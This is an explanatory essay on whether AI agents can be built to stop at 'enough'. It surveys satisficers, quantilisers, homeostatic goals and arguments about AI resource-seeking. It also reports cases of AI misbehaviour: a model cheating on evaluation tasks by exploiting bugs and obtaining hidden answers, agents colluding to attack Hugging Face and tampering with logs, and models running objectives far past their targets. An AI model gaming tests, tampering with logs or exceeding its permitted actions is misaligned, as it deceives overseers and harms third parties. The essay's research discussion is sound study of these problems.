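When there were two independent quantities, both models sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well until step 42, when it began adding to a quantity that didn't need it. By step 100 that quantity was 227 units too high. In another run, it began consuming steadily more at step 31, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once. The quantity was then almost 11,000 units above its target, and the model was losing about 110,000 points a step to gain 325.

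In another task, the models could divide up to 10 units per step between two stocks, each of which earned fewer points per unit as it grew. A separate penalty discouraged imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one stock from step 11 onwards. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points. In the other stock, they would have earned 6.3 and reduced the imbalance penalty, which had reached 460. GPT-4o mini did much the same from step 6 of a run whose instructions recommended balance. Adding that advice improved performance but didn't prevent such failures.

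Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often this happened. They say some runs succeeded throughout and many went well for tens of steps. The step numbers given here come from runs they picked to illustrate failures, so these figures aren't typical.

They suggest four explanations:

- The model copies patterns in its own earlier actions.
- It falls back on maximising when it is unsure what to do.
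- Its training added different goals together, which can favour pursuing one and ignoring the rest.
- A long, repetitive task disturbs its internal state.

Several details favour copying as the explanation. In the run that ended 11,000 units too high, the amounts rose by exactly 5 each time: 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. The supply was unlimited, so an agent that wanted to consume as much as possible could have asked for a million units immediately. In a task about harvesting a renewable crop, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the full stock, according to the task's growth formula. This looks like the same kind of repetition, but here it led the model to take too little.

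Copying can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much in the same task, which looks more like greed. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract proposes copying as the cause, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several goals.

### Cheating to pass

More recent systems have pursued scores in ways that are harder to explain as confusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR counted the model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task ruled out. In one case, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

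METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It does not report a rate, and cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If METR counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it excludes the cheating attempts, the horizon is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

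OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

These results show a model pursuing a score in ways that defeat the purpose of the test, but not that its desire for the score is endless. A student who cares only about passing may cheat in an exam and stop once she has done enough to pass.

### Days spent on the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR during a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Their *Brief independent investigation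 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The agents may have carried on because they thought the scorer might reject their answers, even though their persistence looks like insatiability. That would be the same reason the other agent kept counting its million paperclips. To show that they were insatiable, an experiment would need to find that they carried on after they knew the scorer had accepted a perfect score.

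Training could also have produced the behaviour as a habit, if studying the scorer had been rewarded in earlier tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants anyone investigating such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agents' own records are not fully reliable, since 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

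### How to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter could start with a system that has begun to pursue a score past its purpose, then change one thing at a time:

- **Its history.** Replace the record of its past actions with one that shows no pattern, but keep the current state and the rules the same. A system that was copying itself should stop. One that wants the score should carry on.
- **Its understanding.** Ask it to predict the score that each available action would bring, and correct any mistakes. If it was confused, this should change what it does. If GPT-4o mini correctly predicted a loss of 110,000 points and still consumed more, confusion about the score would not be the explanation.
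- **What pays.** Arrange things so that the trick it learned in training no longer raises the score but an unfamiliar one does, and tell it so. A habit should persist at least for a while, whereas a system that wants the score should switch to the new trick.

A system that passed all three tests for score-seeking might still have a goal it could reach. An experimenter can test this by letting the system reach the score it needs for that goal, proving to it that nothing can take the score away, and then offering more points in exchange for a small amount of some other reward it has been shown to value. A system that only wanted a passing score would decline the trade. One that kept accepting would still want more points, at least at the levels tested.

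Even then, its utility might have a ceiling, and its desire might not be growing. The experimenter would have to offer gambles on very large scores to look for a ceiling. She could look for growth by comparing copies that have the same score and the same knowledge of the task but different records of past success, and seeing whether the more successful ones give up more for the next point.

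## Can an agent be built that stops at enough?

An agent whose utility has a ceiling may still never stop working, like the one that kept recounting its million paperclips. Researchers have therefore tried to make agents stop by changing the rule they use to choose actions, or by giving them goals under which going further is a mistake.

### Accepting what is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice", from "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. A satisficer sets a standard and accepts any option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above $300,000 instead of waiting for the highest one.

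Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an artificial satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose standard is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has met the standard and can stop without recounting them. An agent that maximised min(x, 9), where x is the number of paperclips, would recount them, because a 10 per cent chance of having none leaves its expected utility at 8.1.

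But an agent that only requires a high enough expected utility can accept a gamble that will almost certainly fail. One reader of Armstrong's post noticed that the satisficer would accept a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected utility is 10. The agent with the cap would prefer nine paperclips for certain, though the cap still leaves it checking its work.

The rule also leaves open which acceptable option a satisficer chooses. Making nine paperclips in a workshop and turning a city into paperclips both meet the standard. Armstrong argues that the satisficer could equally well turn itself into a maximiser. Because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, becoming one yields at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers. If a self-improving agent can rewrite its own program more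 easily than it can work out a detailed plan, becoming a maximiser may be its easiest way to meet the standard.

Another reader gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally needs an expected utility of 9 and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected utility to 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

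Sally could instead decide before the toss to turn down the 9, and keep to that plan. She would then act like a maximiser on the show without becoming one for the rest of her life. If the losing prize were 9 paperclips, she would meet her standard without changing anything. So a satisficer only sometimes has a reason to become a maximiser. But it never has a reason not to, which is a problem for designers because an agent that is indifferent to a dangerous option might take it.

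Requiring the agent's expected utility to stay above the standard doesn't help. According to a reply under Armstrong's post, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it met the standard, so that it could never learn anything that would lower its expected utility.

### A target with an upper limit

A satisficer can accept becoming a maximiser because its standard has no upper limit. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong therefore considers agents that maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f rises in some places and falls in others.

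In his example, the agent wants its expected utility to be above 4 and below 6. It has three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, and the agent picks from the other two. Suppose it plans to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The three pairs are equally likely, so its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. An agent that always took the larger number would expect (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is above the range. Every other strict ranking of the three actions also misses the range, so this agent would gain nothing by turning itself into a maximiser.

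Such an agent may still have reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent. Suppose three options have utilities of 0, 4 and 11, and chance leaves the agent only two of them. If it is left with 0 and 4, it can't get more than 4. It would do better to commit in advance to a plan that averages 5 over the three possible pairs. Armstrong calls the design highly unstable. The design can also give the agent a reason to avoid information. An agent facing an even chance of 0 or 10 has an expected utility of 5, but once it learns the result, its expected utility becomes 0 or 10. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the agent doesn't maximise expected utility.

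Armstrong admits that the rule doesn't exclude mixing an extreme policy with an inefficient one. The agent could reach its target by tossing a coin, then seizing a power station for a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and doing nothing if it lands tails.

### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2016) limits how hard an agent searches, not how much it achieves. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. A q-quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 per cent. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

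MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's main result. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times the expected harm from the trusted distribution, and for a 0.01-quantiliser it is at most 100 times. The proof is short. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser takes a with probability P(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the best fraction and 0 if it isn't. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) P(a) is therefore never more than p(a)/q, and so

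Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

Suppose a person doing a job would cause a disaster one time in a million. A 0.01-quantiliser would cause one at most one time in 10,000, and it would reach that rate only if every disastrous action ranked among the best 1 per cent. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always takes the highest-ranked action, even if a person would almost never take it.

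No rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility than a quantiliser. A rule that gave some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the guarantee if only that action did harm. A rule that keeps the guarantee therefore does best by giving the highest-utility actions exactly 1/q times their trusted probability and the rest none, which is what a quantiliser does.

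This bound is stricter than the KL penalties that developers use to train language models. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the probability of a badly overrated response from one in a million to one in 100 while incurring almost no KL penalty. A 0.01-quantiliser could raise it to at most one in 10,000. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. But when n is 60,000, as in Gao and colleagues' largest test, the bound permits a great deal of harm.

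The guarantee also covers Armstrong's worry. If a person in the agent's position would build a maximiser one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantiliser will do so at most one time in ten million.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose observed rewards may be false. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward reaches a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, 10 per cent of states reach it, and 1 per cent of all states show a false reward. Even if all the false ones are in that 10 per cent, nine out of ten states in the group show their true reward, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximiser would go to the state with the highest observed reward, which might well be false.

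### When quantilising goes wrong

The bound weakens quickly when a quantiliser makes many choices. Suppose a trading program buys or sells a share 20 times, and the trusted distribution gives each choice an even chance. If the program quantilises each choice separately with q = ½, every choice can become certain, so the probability of a particular sequence of trades can rise from about one in a million to 1. If that sequence would crash the market, expected harm rises by a factor of about a million. Quantilising whole sequences would limit the factor to 2, but the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for repeated decisions, but it assumes that the costs are independent, which they aren't when the harm comes from a combination of trades.

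Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, asks when the method is the best one available, given that designers have left some effects out of the utility function:

- If the missing effects are all losses, which may be enormous, quantilising gives the best guarantee.
- If the missing losses can't exceed a known amount, a maximiser may do better.
- If the missing effects may be enormous gains or enormous losses, only imitating the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. A quantiliser might keep the actions with large losses and drop those with the gains that made up for them.

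A smaller q isn't always better. Suppose the trusted distribution has an average utility of 10 and an average hidden loss of 1, so imitating it gives a net utility of 9. If the best tenth of its actions have an average utility of 30, a 0.1-quantiliser is guaranteed at least 30 − 10 = 20. If the best hundredth average 40, a 0.01-quantiliser is guaranteed only 40 − 100 = −60. To choose q, designers have to estimate the hidden loss, the quantity they know least about.

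Safety also depends on having a trustworthy distribution. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilisers among the decision-makers that tend to seek power, but their quantiliser draws from a list on which every option is equally likely. If most of the best options require power, a random choice among them will usually lead the agent to seek it. A distribution based on human behaviour avoids this only because people rarely try to seize power. Such a distribution also rules out anything a person would never do, which makes the agent less useful for problems that people can't solve. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

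A quantiliser doesn't treat any amount as enough either. It searches less hard than a maximiser, but the utility function it uses to rank actions may have no upper bound.

### Returning to a set point

Animals treat some amounts as enough. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines the theory that animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near set points with the theory that they learn to maximise reward. In its model, an animal's drive is its distance from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If an animal's temperature is 35 degrees and its set point is 37, warming up by 1.5 degrees earns a reward of 1.5. Warming up by 5 degrees takes it to 40, which is 3 degrees from the set point, so the reward is 2 − 3 = −1.

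They prove that, for an animal that discounts future rewards, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted distance from the set point. If time passes in steps, the return is

Σ γ^t (D_t − D_(t+1)) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The return can never exceed D₀, the animal's starting distance from its set point, so an animal that starts at its set point can't gain anything by getting cold and warming up again. If γ is 0.9, moving 10 units away and coming back a step later gives a return of −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. Without discounting, the return would be 0, and the animal would be indifferent between making the detour and staying put.

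An agent with nothing more to gain can still have a lot to protect. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a cue. On the first day the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. Agents in a simulation of Keramati and Gutkin's model learned to do the same.

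An agent that acts on predicted threats may keep finding more of them. Suppose it is at its set point, but each step carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that permanently moves it 10 units away. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is about −0.91, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.91 to remove the risk. It could then try to remove rarer faults. As with the agent that recounts its paperclips, a small loss from acting would stop it, but only if its goal includes that loss. An animal that stands guard all night uses up energy, which has its own set point. An agent with a set point only for the temperature of one room would lose nothing by filling the country with spare heaters. Designers could add set points for the resources it uses, but it would then have a reason to use any resources they left out.

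*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats biological goals of this kind as separate constraints to satisfy, not as parts of a total to maximise, and reports that such constraints can violate the independence and continuity conditions. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death no higher than 1 per cent. It rejects a hunt that brings 10 units of food at a 2 per cent risk, and chooses one that brings 6 units at a 1 per cent risk. But if a coin flip decides whether it hunts at all, the dangerous hunt brings 5 units on average at a 1 per cent risk, and the safer one brings 3 at a 0.5 per cent risk, so the animal now prefers the dangerous hunt. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits these preferences, so it makes no sense to ask whether the animal's utility has a ceiling.

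### Losing points for having too much

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar goal for engineered agents with a single objective. The agent's utility is −|ω − return|, where ω is the target return. If ω is 10, a return of 11 is as bad as a return of 9. They argue that a utility function that only flattens out wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still try to increase its return. If utility falls past the target, the agent has a reason to leave spare resources for others. They also propose training policies for many values of ω at once, so users can see which target leads to safe behaviour.

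Designers can apply the formula to each outcome or to the average return. Suppose ω is 10 and a plan gives a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability. The plan gets a perfect score of 0 if the formula is applied to the average, but −10 if it is applied to each outcome. Using the average allows the gambles that are a problem for satisficers. Using each outcome penalizes such gambles, but it gives the agent a reason to keep checking that it has exactly 10.

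An agent of this kind also has to remember how much it has already received, because a tenth point raises its utility but an eleventh lowers it. Standard algorithms don't keep track of this. Because the agent treats a surplus as a loss, it might destroy an extra unit someone gave it, or stop people from giving it more. A language model may not follow such a goal at all, as some *BioBlue* runs showed.

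### Passing a target from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the utility function with an "aspiration set", a set of acceptable average totals that the user specifies. For example, "Buy ten oranges or apples for at most 1 euro each" allows any combination of ten that costs no more than 10 euros in total.

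The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find which average totals it can achieve from each state and after each action. It then passes its target forward. Suppose the target is an average of 10 apples. The agent can achieve any average from 0 to 8 at a small orchard, and from 4 to 20 at a large one.

1. It flips a coin between going to the small orchard with a target of 8 and going to the large one with a target of 12. The average of the two targets is 10.
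2. The coin sends it to the large orchard, where good and bad harvests are equally likely. It can collect between 8 and 24 apples if the harvest is good, and between 0 and 16 if it is bad. Its target of 12 was halfway between 4 and 20, so it now aims for the middle of the new range, which is 16 or 8. The average of these is 12.
3. It continues in this way until the task ends.

Because every target is achievable, the agent gets 10 apples on average across all possible outcomes. After a bad harvest it aims for 8 and doesn't try to make up the shortfall. An agent that had to get 10 apples every time might take extreme actions to get the other two.

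When an agent must control several totals, the averages it can achieve form many-sided shapes that are hard to compute with. Dima and colleagues replace each shape with a simpler one inside it, such as a triangle for two totals, whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. This keeps the method fast, but the method still needs an accurate model of the environment and a task that ends and never returns to an earlier state.

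Many policies usually meet the target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as preferring conservative actions. Most of the safety has to come from these criteria. If the target is an average of 10 apples, a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 apples would meet it. Also limiting the spread of outcomes would exclude this gamble, but the agent might still meet its target by using a maximiser.

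One member of the group has since proposed a different goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI "softly" maximise a measure of human power, meaning people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. They cautiously suggest that this may be safer than having it pursue utility directly, but they don't specify an amount of human power that counts as enough.

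### A modest share for certain

Other researchers assume that an AI will maximise expected utility and ask which utility functions would let people coexist with it. Nick Bostrom calls a goal resource-satiable if a modest amount of resources is enough to achieve it almost fully. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon proposed that an AI whose returns from extra resources diminish quickly enough would prefer a guaranteed small share of the world's resources to a gamble on getting them all.

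Suppose an AI's utility is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the percentage of the world's resources it controls. A bid for all of them has a 90 per cent chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The bid has an expected utility of 0.9, the same as a guaranteed share of 2.3 per cent. If the bid were 99.9 per cent likely to succeed, a guaranteed share of 6.9 per cent would match it. An AI with linear utility would need guaranteed shares of 90 and 99.9 per cent to match the same two bids.

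The AI also has to trust the people making the offer. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will break their promise and leave it with nothing, their offer can't be worth more than 0.8, however large the share, so it will make the 90 per cent bid. Like other timid agents, it will turn down some excellent gambles that its owners might want it to take.

### One insatiable preference among many

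Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that satiable goals would help. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that people stop wanting oxygen once they have enough, but that many would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy. The sum of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable, so an AI with many preferences needs only one that never satiates to have a use for all the remaining resources in the universe. That preference could be a wish to be certain of success, or to defend something forever against distant aliens.

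If the AI gives up nothing to get more resources and has no other use for them, the argument is sound, because another unit makes the AI slightly better off however little weight the insatiable preference has. Having more preferences also makes it more likely that at least one is insatiable, as the argument claims. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 63 per cent with 100 preferences, and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

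But getting resources can also have effects the AI wants to avoid, and a preference that never ends can still be outweighed every time. Suppose an extra unit of resources adds 0.001 to the AI's utility, but getting it harms people, which subtracts 0.002. The AI will leave that unit alone. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that as an AI becomes more capable, it can do more with the same effort, so laziness would restrain it less and less. Concern for people needn't weaken in this way. If the AI values leaving the Earth alone more than using it to serve its insatiable preference, it will expand elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the AI would give up little by sparing people, but say it would need a reason to do so. Having many preferences also makes such a reason more likely, but doesn't ensure that it is strong enough.

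An AI might also have an insatiable preference for something other than resources. Like the consumer who always wants a little less noise, it could always want more of something that takes nothing from anyone.

The weight matters most when taking more is risky. Suppose we add w·x to the utility function of the AI that was offered a share. The table gives the smallest guaranteed percentage of the world's resources that the AI would accept instead of trying to take everything.

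| Chance that the bid succeeds | w = 0 | w = 0.0001 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 80 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 89 | 98 |

With w = 0.001, the insatiable preference contributes only a tenth as much utility as the satiable one, even if the AI gets all the world's resources. The AI still settles for 4.3 per cent of them when a bid for power has a 90 per cent chance of success, but it demands 89 per cent when the chance is 99 per cent. A small insatiable preference therefore makes a large difference only when the bid is almost certain to succeed.

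Larger prizes have a similar effect. With the same weight, the resources of a thousand worlds would add 100 to the AI's utility, while everything else it wants could add at most 1. This depends on the extra term being unbounded. If that term had a low upper bound, the AI would always want more but would never risk much to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a fully satisfied AI could be dangerous. It might see people as a threat because they could build a rival, or it might make the Earth uninhabitable while gathering the resources it needed. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* calls the argument about adding preferences a simplification of a deeper one. They think a mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little, not too hard, and without building anything that pushes harder. *Can we just make it lazy?* compares such an AI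 to a lazy person who creates a hard-working servant, and concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

The servant is Armstrong's maximiser, and a quantiliser's bound would limit the chance of building one. But the bound applies only to an agent that follows the rule exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if developers trained an AI to be lazy, they would get a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI grew more capable and changed itself. They base this on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, not on an experiment. Developers could begin to test the prediction by training a model to stop at a set amount, then making it more capable and giving it an easy way to delegate the rest.
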